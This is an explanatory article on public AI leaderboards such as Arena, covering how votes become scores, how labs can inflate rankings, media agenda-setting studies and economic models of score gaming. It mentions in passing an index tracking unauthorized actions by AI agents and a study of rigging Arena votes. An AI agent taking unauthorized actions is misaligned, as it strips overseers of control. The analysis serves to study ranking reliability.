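# Public AI Rankings and Leaderboards as Instruments of Influence

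## What public AI rankings are, and what it means to use one for influence

A public AI ranking is a published ordering of AI models or of the companies that build them, known as labs. Most of the models are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They answer written requests and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Buyers can learn little from a technical description about how well such a system works, and few people have time to try dozens of them, so they often rely on rankings instead. A top-ranked lab can therefore draw attention that a lab in tenth place does not, even if users would hardly notice the difference between their products.

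The best-known ranking is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a vote leaderboard that began in 2023 as a university research project and is now a company. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first of 427 models in the text ranking of 22 November 2026, which was based on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

Other rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer, and an automatic check marks each result as a pass or fail. Solving one more task raises the score by about 1.5 percentage points. A composite index averages several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, builds its Intelligence Index from nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding,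 science and general. Each category counts for a quarter of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for a tenth. The company chooses these weights, and different ones could reverse the order of two models with close scores.

Safety scorecards grade the AI companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts give companies letter grades on subjects such as risk assessment and governance. Some newer safety rankings rank models instead. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company added an Alignment Index on 8 October to track failures such as unauthorized actions by AI agents.

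Traders in prediction markets also produce a ranking, by buying and selling contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has listed contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. Arena's text ranking is the settlement source for these contracts, so a change in that ranking can change which traders get paid.

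### How Arena turns votes into a score

A visitor to Arena types any request. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation, then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena also lets visitors choose models by name, but its *FAQ* states that votes cast this way do not count towards the ranking.

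Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*. They chose paired comparison because a large and varied crowd is unlikely to share one grading standard, and picking the better of two answers is easier than giving each a mark. There is no answer key, so the votes record preference. They found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which is some reassurance, but voters may still sometimes reward an answer for being pleasant or well laid out. Arena now adjusts its scores for style.

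Raw win percentages would make a poor ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every model one number, the Arena score, and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A and B are the two models' scores. A computer searches for the scores that make the actual votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss.

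Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a player's rating after each game and so gives recent games more weight. It later switched to fitting all the votes together, regardless of their order. LMSYS, the research group then running the site, explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that this was possible because Arena has the full record of votes and most models, unlike chess players, don't improve or decline after release. LMSYS acknowledged that this assumption is less reliable for models that companies host themselves and can change without notice.

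For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The higher-rated model should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64%, of the votes. *The Token Games* (2026), a study that rates models by puzzle duels on the same curve, gives the same figure. For an 11-point lead, the exponent is −0.0275, 10 to that power is about 0.94, and the expected share is about 52%.

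On 22 November, Gemini 4 Neon in third place led Claude Opus 4.7 in tenth by 11 points on Arena's leaderboard. With a gap that small, voters comparing the two would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.7 about 48 times in 100. In a version of the leaderboard that Arena published earlier that month, 100 points separated first place from roughly 120th.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 500 to every score would change no prediction, so 1,527 is not an amount of ability and can't be compared with a score from a different leaderboard. Arena's published margins of error point to the base-10 formula above, but a technical post by Arena describes the scores as the statistical model's coefficients multiplied by 400. With natural logarithms, that would make a 100-point lead worth only 56% of votes. A model with 4,273 votes had a margin of 10 points, which is about what the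 base-10 formula implies, while the natural-logarithm version would give 24.

### Why neighbouring ranks are often ties

Votes are a sample, and another week's visitors would have produced slightly different scores. Arena therefore gives each score a 95% confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval narrows as votes accumulate. In the earlier November table, the leading model scored 1,526, plus or minus 10, and the runner-up scored 1,522, plus or minus 5. With margins that wide, a four-point gap is too small to show which model was better.

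Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. The best rank is where the model would stand if its true score were at the top of its confidence interval and every rival's were at the bottom. The worst rank is where it would stand in the reverse case. The two leading models each had a spread of 1 to 3, while the model in 24th place, with just under 4,000 votes, had a spread of 9 to 50.

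Arena calls two models tied if their spreads overlap, which is a cautious rule. Second and third place in that table were 11 points apart and counted as tied. A direct test of the gap would have a margin of about 8 points, if the two errors are independent, and would probably find a real difference. So Arena counts some small but real differences as ties. The rank column has the opposite fault, because it separates models even when they are tied. Models could share a rank under the method that Chiang and colleagues described, but now each gets its own, so a reader who looks only at the ranks always sees a single winner.

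Confidence intervals account only for sampling error. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) compared rating systems and found that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, it could rate new models too highly. Arena reweights its data to allow for uneven matchmaking, and its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears. That minimum is low, because a model with about that many votes has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, enough to span dozens of places.

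### Measurement and influence

People use a ranking for measurement when they consult it to learn how models compare, and for influence when they use it to change what others notice, believe or buy. The same score can serve both purposes. A software developer may read Gemini 4 Carbon's score to decide whether to try the model, while Google can put that score in an advertisement.

Labs see the second use. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. Investors have reason to watch the rankings of companies they might back, and they have put $250 million into Arena itself.

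Press reports vary in how much of the uncertainty they mention. *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026), published in July, built its story on Anthropic holding the top five places. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the Arena tables, is more careful. Its September edition said that the votes reflect users' subjective preferences and that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, though it still led with which Chinese models had entered the upper ranks.

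Arena lists the typical cost of a task beside each model's score. For buyers comparing the two, the size of a score gap matters more than rank. On 22 November, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 1,481 at about one cent per task, while the leader scored 1,527 at five cents. Under Arena's rating formula, that 46-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer about 57% of the time, and many buyers would not pay five times as much for that advantage.

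A lab can use a ranking for influence without misleading anyone, for example by building a better model, earning a higher score and advertising it. But attention tends to follow rank, and scores near the top are very close. On 22 November, seven more points would have moved the tenth-placed model up to fifth, and a seven-point lead means winning 51 votes in 100. A lab can therefore gain several places from a change that almost no user would notice, so small advantages are worth pursuing whether or not they improve the product.

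### Five ways to raise a score

Everyone wants a ranking to reward real improvement. The first table in *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine models, with Vicuna-13b at the top. By November 2026, Vicuna-13b was 393rd. Models have become much better since 2023, and trickery could not explain so large a fall.

Tuning to the test means shaping a model to suit the scoring method, so that its score rises more than the quality the score is meant to measure. The usual example is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta entered an experimental version on LMArena's leaderboard that was adapted for conversation and differed from the version it released. In the sample data published with *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard's code, the experimental version ranks ninth, one place above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the November 2026 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 161st and the public version of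 Maverick was 260th. Newer models had pushed both down, but that can't explain the 99-place gap between them.

In selective disclosure, a lab tests many versions of a model, or runs many benchmarks, and publishes only the best results. Every published number may still be accurate. Arena's policy lets labs test several unreleased variants under code names and see the scores privately. Critics dispute this practice. If a lab tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 10 points, the best score will on average be about 8 points too high by luck alone. That is more than the gap between first and second place on 22 November. To address this, Arena marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

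False data matter most when those being ranked supply their own figures. Temple University's business school sent the magazine U.S. News & World Report false information about its students for several years, and in 2021 a jury convicted the school's former dean of fraud. Arena collects its own votes, so a lab has no figures to falsify. But when a lab reports its own benchmark results, outsiders have to trust the lab unless they can rerun the test.

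The remaining way to influence a ranking is to interfere with the votes or prices themselves, which outsiders can do as easily as labs. Hiding the models' names stops voters from favouring a brand only if they can't work out which model wrote which answer. Someone who can recognize a model's answers can vote for it whenever it appears, an attack that *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines. On a prediction market, the equivalent is to buy contracts to push up the price, which also raises the probability that other people infer from it.

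Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in quality, which covers everything described here except real improvement. The two are harder to separate in practice. For example, a lab that trains its model to write clearer answers because Arena's voters like them is tuning to the test, but it may also be improving the product.

Social scientists described the general problem decades before AI leaderboards existed. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for moving it. On Arena, this would mean scores that no longer track what users prefer. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily people rely on a number for decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Labs might, for example, build models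 to win short comparisons between anonymous models' answers, and neglect uses that no leaderboard counts. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, sees an imbalance that makes both problems more likely. Raising scores is expensive, but labs know much better how to do it than anyone knows how to design tests worth doing well on.

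## Studies of how media attention and rank order shape what people notice

Changing a ranking influences people only if they notice the change and act on it. Researchers have studied how media attention affects what people notice for more than fifty years, mostly using political news. They call this effect agenda-setting, meaning the media's influence on which subjects people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those subjects. A smaller set of experiments tests how seeing a popularity ranking beforehand affects people's choices. Both lines of research began outside AI, and there is still little direct evidence about AI rankings.

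### The Chapel Hill study

Agenda-setting theory goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), which studied the 1968 US presidential campaign in the university town of Chapel Hill, North Carolina. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 undecided registered voters, who should be the most open to campaign messages. Each voter named the main problems the government ought to work on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and television newscasts gave to each campaign issue.

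The two lists matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 between the emphasis on issues in major news items and the voters' priorities (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is less impressive than it looks because it is based on only five main issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). It also describes the voters as a group, and their combined priorities could match the news even if hardly any single voter ranked the issues in that order. Later comparisons have mostly found correlations of 0.5 or higher, which is still substantial.

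None of this shows whether the media shaped voters' concerns or followed them. Editors want readers, so they may have been covering what voters already cared about. The Vietnam War and the riots of 1968 could also have shaped both lists, since they would have worried voters and filled newspapers in any case. McCombs and Shaw measured both lists once, at about the same time, and wrote only that the media "may well" determine the important issues. The same problem arises with AI rankings. If a model takes first place, gets press coverage and gains users, the ranking may have caused the coverage and the new users, or the model may simply be better.

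### Experiments that altered the news

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) edited newscasts to test whether coverage shapes public concern or the reverse. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to come to a Yale office on six consecutive days. On the middle four days, participants watched what they believed was the previous evening's national newscast, but the researchers had spliced in old stories about a chosen problem and removed others. Participants rated the importance of eight national problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last.

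In the first experiment, 13 people saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second of eight problems in the first group's ranking, while its rank in the control group did not change. On an importance scale from 4 to 20, the two groups' adjusted changes differed by about 1.7 points. In the second experiment, defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw defence stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories. Eight stories about inflation had no detectable effect, which the researchers attribute to viewers having rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20 before the experiment, leaving little room for an increase. If this carries over to AI, a little-known lab has more to gain from coverage than a famous one.

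The researchers also looked for what they called priming, in which news coverage changes the standards by which people judge a leader. When viewers rated the president's performance, they gave more weight to the problems featured in the news. Similarly, a buyer who reads a lot about leaderboards might start to judge AI companies by their rank.

These groups were small. The researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, rather than individuals, to each condition, so there were even fewer independent observations than participants, and the results are less certain than the significance tests imply. In *News That Matters*, Iyengar and Kinder later supported a longer series of such experiments with opinion surveys. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, considered laboratory work of this kind the most convincing evidence of media effects then available, but noted its main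 limitation, that people may not react in a laboratory as they would at home.

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran a field experiment with American news outlets. Over nearly five years they persuaded 48 mostly small outlets to work with them, and 33 of these took part in the main experiment. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publication and used the other as the control. Because the publication week was random, neither readers' interests nor outside events could explain a consistent difference between the weeks.

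They ran 35 of these trials between October 2014 and March 2016. Each trial produced roughly three additional articles, most of them in outlets that few Americans read. On the first day after publication, Twitter users posted 19.4% more about the policy area than they otherwise would have, and the number of separate authors rose by 23.9%. Over the week, the articles produced about 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's volume, and the effect had faded to about zero by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position, a much smaller change than the one in volume.

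This is the best evidence for the theory, and it settles the direction of influence for the kind of story the outlets wrote. Those stories were not breaking news, since they could wait for a randomly chosen date. Rankings often change because a lab has released a new model, which the press would have covered anyway. The ranking alone could therefore add much less attention than the new model receives in total.

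### How a ranking gets onto the agenda

If coverage moves attention, interested parties will try to influence coverage, and agenda-building research examines how they do it. An essay from the US Social Science Research Council (SSRC) describes candidates and leading journalists shaping election news together. Editors must cover some events but can choose whether to cover others, and candidates and journalists both try to exploit events and even create them.

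News outlets can usually choose whether to cover a change on a leaderboard, and it is easy to cover because a reporter gets a winner, a loser, a number and a date without having to test any model. The communication scholar Oscar Gandy used the term "information subsidy" for ready-made material that saves journalists work. A press release is the standard example, but readers know that it comes from an interested party. When a lab announces that it came first in someone else's ranking, it also gives journalists ready-made material, and the ranking's independence makes the claim more credible.

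*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field widened from the prominence of issues to a second level, the attributes of issues and candidates. If two newspapers cover a candidate equally often, but one emphasizes the candidate's experience and the other honesty, their readers could form different pictures of the same person. A story about an AI model could likewise emphasize its price, its speed, how often its answers contain made-up facts or how it handles private data. A story built on a ranking emphasizes position, so a model that does nearly as well as the leader at a fifth of the cost comes across as a runner-up.

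Rankings could therefore work at both levels, by getting a lab into the news and by shaping how people compare it with others. This extends the theory to a new case, and nobody seems to have tested it by giving readers the same article about an AI model with and without its rank. Press reports that lead with Arena ranks fit the idea, but they show only that journalists use rankings. For a ranking to influence readers, they would also have to remember the rank and give it weight.

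### A music market with visible ranks

Rankings reach people through news stories, but buyers may also see the ordered list itself. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the best-known test of such a list's effects in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

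In each of two experiments, the site sent a fifth of its visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors to a world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero, so each world was a separate run from the same starting point. The independent group's downloads measured how appealing a song was when nobody could see what others had chosen.

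In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, with download counts beside them. In the second, the site listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much as a leaderboard does. Salganik and colleagues found that in both experiments the popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than it would by chance between independent groups. Both effects were stronger with the sorted list.

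Appeal still had some effect. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the *New York Times Magazine* in 2007, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another. A song among the top five for appeal had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

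The change from the first experiment to the second is the most relevant one for leaderboards, but it involved more than one difference. Sorting the list made popularity more obvious and also put popular songs where visitors would see them first. The median visitor listened to only one song, so a high position may have helped a song even among people who didn't care what others liked. The share of female visitors also rose from 36% to 74%. The researchers doubted that this made much difference, and a later repeat with a rather different group gave similar results. The distinction between position and popularity may hardly matter to a lab, since first place on a leaderboard brings both.

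#### When the ranking was false

The 2006 experiments showed people true counts. Salganik and Watts (2008) tested the effect of false ones in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants. Once a true popularity order had formed, they reversed it, so that new visitors saw the least popular song with the highest count and the most popular song with the lowest.

Most songs that the researchers had moved up the list went on to gain real popularity, and most that they had moved down lost it. Weak songs that started at the top of the false ranking kept attracting more downloads than their appeal alone would have earned. The best songs were the exception. They started at the bottom but recovered in the long run because enough visitors found and liked them. The false ranking also weakened the link between appeal and popularity across the market, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall.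 It therefore hurt the people using it as well as the bands it had demoted.

Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people may follow the crowd, but a substantial number resist it and pick what they think is best. Their choices give later arrivals a reason to choose the same way, and the better option gains ground. This requires people who can tell which option is better and who bother to check. Anyone can judge a song in three minutes, but finding out whether one AI model is more reliable than another on a company's own documents may take days, which would slow the correction. However, a company with money at stake has more reason to check than a teenager choosing free music.

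The feedback in these experiments depended on people seeing the ranking before they made the choices that fed into it. Arena's blind voting mostly prevents this. A model wrongly ranked first there could still bring its lab press coverage and customers, but the ranking should not bring the model more wins. Rankings based on usage lack this protection. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) notes that OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models, publishes a list of the most used models. A developer can pick a model near the top of that list and help keep it there, which is close to the set-up of the second music experiment.

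### How far these results carry

Agenda-setting research began when most Americans got their national news from a few television networks and a local paper. A developer who follows AI researchers on social media and a retired person who watches the evening news may now share almost no sources, which raises the question of whether anything still sets a common agenda. King and colleagues partly answered it with an experiment that used small outlets in the age of social media and still found similar effects among Democrats and Republicans, men and women, and people in every region. However, the experiment covered only Twitter users and ended in 2016. Fragmentation may also matter less for AI rankings than for politics, because a lab trying to win developers and corporate buyers does not need to reach the general public if the specialist press follows the same few leaderboards.

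Another objection is that the effects are small. The 62.7% figure compares a week's extra posts with the posts on one ordinary day. Compared with the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%. The researchers noted that their effects were about a hundredth of the size of the Twitter reaction to a new episode of the TV drama *Scandal*. But the experiment tested only a very small amount of news. The researchers also looked informally at stories that only the *New York Times* had, and found that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% in a day after one about fracking and drinking water. A single hand-picked case can't establish a typical effect, but it suggests that larger outlets have larger effects. Even so, a burst of attention that fades within a week matters much less than a lasting reputation.

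People also choose their own news. Those who read about AI leaderboards probably care about AI already, so coverage may reach only people who would have noticed a new model anyway. The New Haven experiments don't rule this out, since they paid people to watch stories that they might have skipped at home. King and colleagues' trials are better evidence on this point, because the outlets published to their normal audiences and discussion still rose. McCombs and Shaw studied a version of the problem in 1968. Voters who leaned towards one candidate mostly had priorities closer to those of the news as a whole than to those of the coverage about their own candidate, which is not what one would expect if people took in only the news that suited them.

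The largest gap in this evidence is between noticing a product and buying it. The Twitter posts and songs in these studies were free, whereas a company that changes its AI supplier has to pay for the new service, test it and often rewrite some of its software. Media research gives good reason to think coverage can put a lab on a buyer's shortlist, but very little reason to think it can persuade the buyer to choose that lab.

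### The evidence on AI rankings themselves

No study appears to have measured what happens to a lab's press coverage, downloads, usage or share price after its place in an AI ranking changes, even among preprints, where most work on leaderboards comes out. This absence is weak evidence that rank changes have no effect, because labs and marketplaces hold most of the relevant data and have little reason to publish it. Several studies address related questions.

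*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Five knew little or nothing about AI leaderboards beforehand. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of their usage came from recommendations. The paper concludes that all eight distrusted rankings yet still used them as rough guides. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the five who barely knew that rankings existed, and with the paper's own count of only three people who used a leaderboard to narrow their options. The interviewers also showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of the opinions may have formed during the interview.

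The study interviewed only eight people, recruited through one Canadian university and personal contacts, so it can't show how common any of this is. The interviews suggest that rankings may have more influence indirectly than directly, because a researcher who never opens a leaderboard may take advice from someone who does. Rankings also mattered where professional norms required them. All three specialists in natural language processing said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best current models, while the researchers in other fields reported no such pressure.

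Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the usage of 358 versions of AI models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The median leading version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and a year later about 4% of that share remained. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of what it lost. Buyers on this marketplace switch quickly when something better arrives.

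OpenRouter's customers may be switching because they tried the new model and found it better, or because they saw it ranked higher on a leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues measured capability with benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, which buyers can also read. A higher score goes with both a better model and a better rank, so the effects of capability and published rank would look much the same in these data. A leading version's share of use halved in about nine weeks for programming and about seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. This counts against the idea that everyone simply follows the headline ranking, since translation buyers had access to the same overall rankings as programmers. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to switch, because changing models there means editing one line of text. Large companies with long contracts probably respond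 more slowly.

Studies of share prices have a similar problem, because they look at the release of new models. On the day of a release, investors learn about a model's abilities, its price and its maker's plans all at once, and its rank is at most one item among these. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading AI developers. In the three trading days around a release, the stocks most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by about 1.1% on average, compared with about 0.3% around 36 releases by other developers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that shares in the Chinese lab Zhipu AI fell by 35% when a competitor released Kimi K3, while Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also build models, had no significant losses. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines both share prices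 and bond yields around release dates.

To separate the effect of rank from that of quality, a study would need models that differ in rank but hardly at all in quality. Such models are common. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 public benchmarks and found that in 12 of them the leading group contained several models that the data could not reliably put in order, so which one came first was partly luck. If models that narrowly took first place gained more coverage or users than models that narrowly missed it, the rank itself would be the likely cause. Researchers have used near-misses to study how college rankings affect applications. The same comparison should be possible for AI with OpenRouter's weekly usage figures and archived copies of the leaderboards.

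## Economic models of when moving a ranking pays

A lab that expects a higher rank to bring attention or customers has to decide how much to spend on its score, beyond what it spends on its models. Economists have studied similar decisions by managers, students and borrowers. One simple economic model covers most of the economists' reasoning.

### One lab's choice

A lab's score s is the quality q of its model plus the points g that it adds by gaming:

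s = q + g

Each extra point brings the lab a reward k. Gaming costs g²/(2a), where a is the lab's skill at gaming. The square makes each further point dearer than the last, and greater skill makes all of them cheaper. Taking quality as given, the lab picks g to maximize reward minus cost:

k(q + g) − g²/(2a)

One more point brings in k and costs about g/a. The lab stops when the two are equal, so g = k·a and

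s = q + k·a

If reward and cost are in millions of dollars, a lab with a skill of 10 facing k = 0.5 adds 5 points, which bring in $2.5 million and cost $1.25 million. The first fraction of a point costs almost nothing, so in this model every lab with any skill games the ranking at least a little. The model represents a lab with scruples, or a reputation to lose, as one with a low a.

Suppose one lab has a quality of 100 and a skill of 10, and its rival has a quality of 95 and a skill of 20. When the reward for a point, k, is 0.25, the better model leads 102.5 to 100. If k rises to 0.5 and neither model changes, they tie at 105. At k = 1, the worse model leads 115 to 110.

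Suppose that quality and skill at gaming are independent across many labs and have equal variance. Gaming then adds k² times as much variance to the scores as quality does, so quality explains 1/(1 + k²) of the total. That share is 80% at k = 0.5, 50% at k = 1 and 20% at k = 2. These figures hold k fixed for illustration, but in practice k depends on how much people trust the ranking and should fall if they trust it less.

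### When everyone expects the gaming

If all labs are equally skilled at gaming, each adds the same k·a points and the order stays correct. Anyone who knows k and a can subtract the inflation, but no lab gains by stopping alone. With a skill of 10 and k = 1, each lab adds 10 points at a cost of 5. A lab that stopped would save the 5 but lose 10 in reward, because observers would still deduct 10 points from its score.

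Economists call this signal-jamming. The standard account is Holmström's (1999) *Managerial Incentive Problems*. In its model, a manager's output is the sum of ability, effort and random noise, with ability and noise normally distributed. Neither the manager nor the employers know the manager's ability at the start. Employers see output but not effort, and competition makes them pay in each period what they expect the manager to produce. In equilibrium they predict the effort correctly, so it doesn't mislead them about ability. The manager still makes the effort because employers would mistake a drop in effort for low ability. If ability never changes, effort fades as the record grows because each new result matters less. If ability keeps changing, some effort persists. Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* corrected some mathematical errors without qualitatively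 changing these results.

An AI lab probably knows more about its own model than Holmström's manager knows about his talent. Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda use that difference to separate signalling models, in which the agent has private information about what observers want to learn, from signal-jamming models, in which it doesn't. The difference hardly matters in the equal-skill case, because k·a doesn't depend on q. A bigger difference is that the manager's effort produces something of value, which pure gaming does not. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm a firm, depending on how well the returns to the manager's reputation match the firm's financial returns.

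If the theory carries over, a new lab has more reason to push up its score than one with a long record. But the quality of each new release is partly unknown, so the pressure on established labs may never fully fade.

### Why higher stakes muddle a score

Observers can subtract inflation only if they know how much each lab has added. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the case where they don't. Agents differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go above it. Observers see only the action an agent takes. As the incentive to take higher actions grows, either because the stakes rise or because the signal becomes easier to manipulate, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

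The worked model is a simple version of this, with quality as the natural action. The full theory also explains where k comes from. Observers who suspect gaming raise their estimate of quality by less than a point for each point of score. With normal distributions and the equal, independent variation assumed above, their best weight on each point is the same 1/(1 + k²). A lab's stakes are the value to it of a one-point rise in its *estimated* quality. k equals the stakes multiplied by that weight, so the stakes equal k(1 + k²).

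| Reward per point of score (k) | Share of score variance due to quality | Stakes that produce this k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.625 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 10 |

Distrust therefore slows the damage. To get from 50% to 20%, k only has to double, but the stakes have to rise fivefold. The added stakes can come from several audiences. Frankel and Kartik note that showing the same actions to more observers can reduce what existing observers learn from them. A developer who consulted a leaderboard when only other developers read it may learn less from it once investors and journalists read it too. Some models of prediction markets show the opposite effect, because traders can profit from a manipulator's losses by correcting the price, but this doesn't carry over to leaderboards, which nobody earns money by correcting.

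The result also depends on which labs are good at gaming. If the labs with the best models also tend to be the best at gaming (a correlation of 0.5), quality explains 75% of the variance at k = 1 instead of 50%. If the correlation is −0.5, quality explains 25%, and once k passes 2, a higher score indicates lower quality. Either correlation is plausible. Large labs have more staff both to improve models and to game rankings, but a lab that cuts corners on its product may also game a test.

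### Reacting less to the score

In a follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) asked what an observer should do about this. In their model, a decision-maker announces in advance how strongly its estimate of quality will respond to the score, and agents then decide how much to game. They assume that the estimate is a linear function of the score, that the decision-maker cares only about accuracy, and that gaming has no value in itself.

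In the main numerical example, quality and gaming ability are again independent and equally varied. If a naive observer gives each point a weight of 1, the agents game the score so much that the average squared error equals the variance of quality. The observer would do just as well by ignoring the score and rating everyone as average. An observer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data settles at about 0.68, where the error is about 32% of that variance. Committing to a lower weight of about 0.59 is best, and reduces the error to 29%.

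Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely affects how well the observer uses the data, because 0.68 is already the best weight for the data it produces. The lower weight also improves the data by reducing gaming. However, once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the scores are more reliable and the observer would do better to use 0.74. If agents foresee this, they won't believe a promise to use 0.59, and the weight returns to 0.68.

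A company choosing a chatbot can't use this advice, since no lab changes its behaviour for one customer among thousands. For this reason, Frankel and Kartik expect a competitive market to settle on the higher weight. The publisher of a composite index, however, can fix its weights in advance and give the most easily gamed benchmarks less weight than their past accuracy would justify. The gain may be modest, because when quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the one that observers would otherwise settle on.

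The advice can also reverse. Someone who is good at tuning a model to a test may also be good at tuning it to a customer's work, in which case buyers should want to know about that skill. In the same example, an observer who gives this skill a weight of more than about 0.38, against 0.62 for quality, should react to the score more strongly than they would at the settled level. A stronger reaction can also be right if the effort to score well is useful in itself.

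### Whether the reward buys improvement

In the economic models so far, labs could only inflate their scores. Labs can also respond to a ranking by building better AI systems, and the design of the test affects which they choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, modelled an evaluator who sees certain features of an agent, but not the effort behind them. If an agent can improve its features by moving effort from what the evaluator wants to something else, no decision rule can induce the wanted effort. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that their set-up simplifies by assuming that costs are linear and that agents always work to raise their score.

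Suppose a lab has 100 hours to prepare for a coding benchmark. An hour of general improvement adds half a point to its score, and an hour of practice on the benchmark's question format adds one point. The lab will spend all its time on the format, and a larger prize won't change that. Suppose a second test is added with unfamiliar formats, where general improvement also adds half a point an hour but format practice adds nothing. If the second test counts double, an hour of general improvement is worth 1.5 points and an hour of format practice is worth 1, so the lab switches to general improvement. If some trick added more points per hour than general improvement on both tests, no weighting of the tests would make the lab switch.

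Labs usually do some of each. In the worked model, suppose a lab can also make real improvement i at a cost of i²/(2b), where b is its skill at improving models. By the same reasoning as before, i = k·b, and the score becomes q + k·b + k·a. Both kinds of effort grow with the reward. For a lab with a skill of 10 at each, doubling k from 1 to 2 adds 20 points to the score, half of them real. If all labs are equally good at improvement, quality still explains only 20% of the variance at k = 2, down from 50% at k = 1. Competition for rank can therefore give users better models while making the ranking a worse guide to which is best.

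Accuracy falls less if labs differ in their skill at improving quality. Suppose this skill varies as much as gaming skill and initial quality do, and is independent of both. Quality after improvement then explains 67% of the variance at k = 1 and 56% at k = 2, and never less than half.

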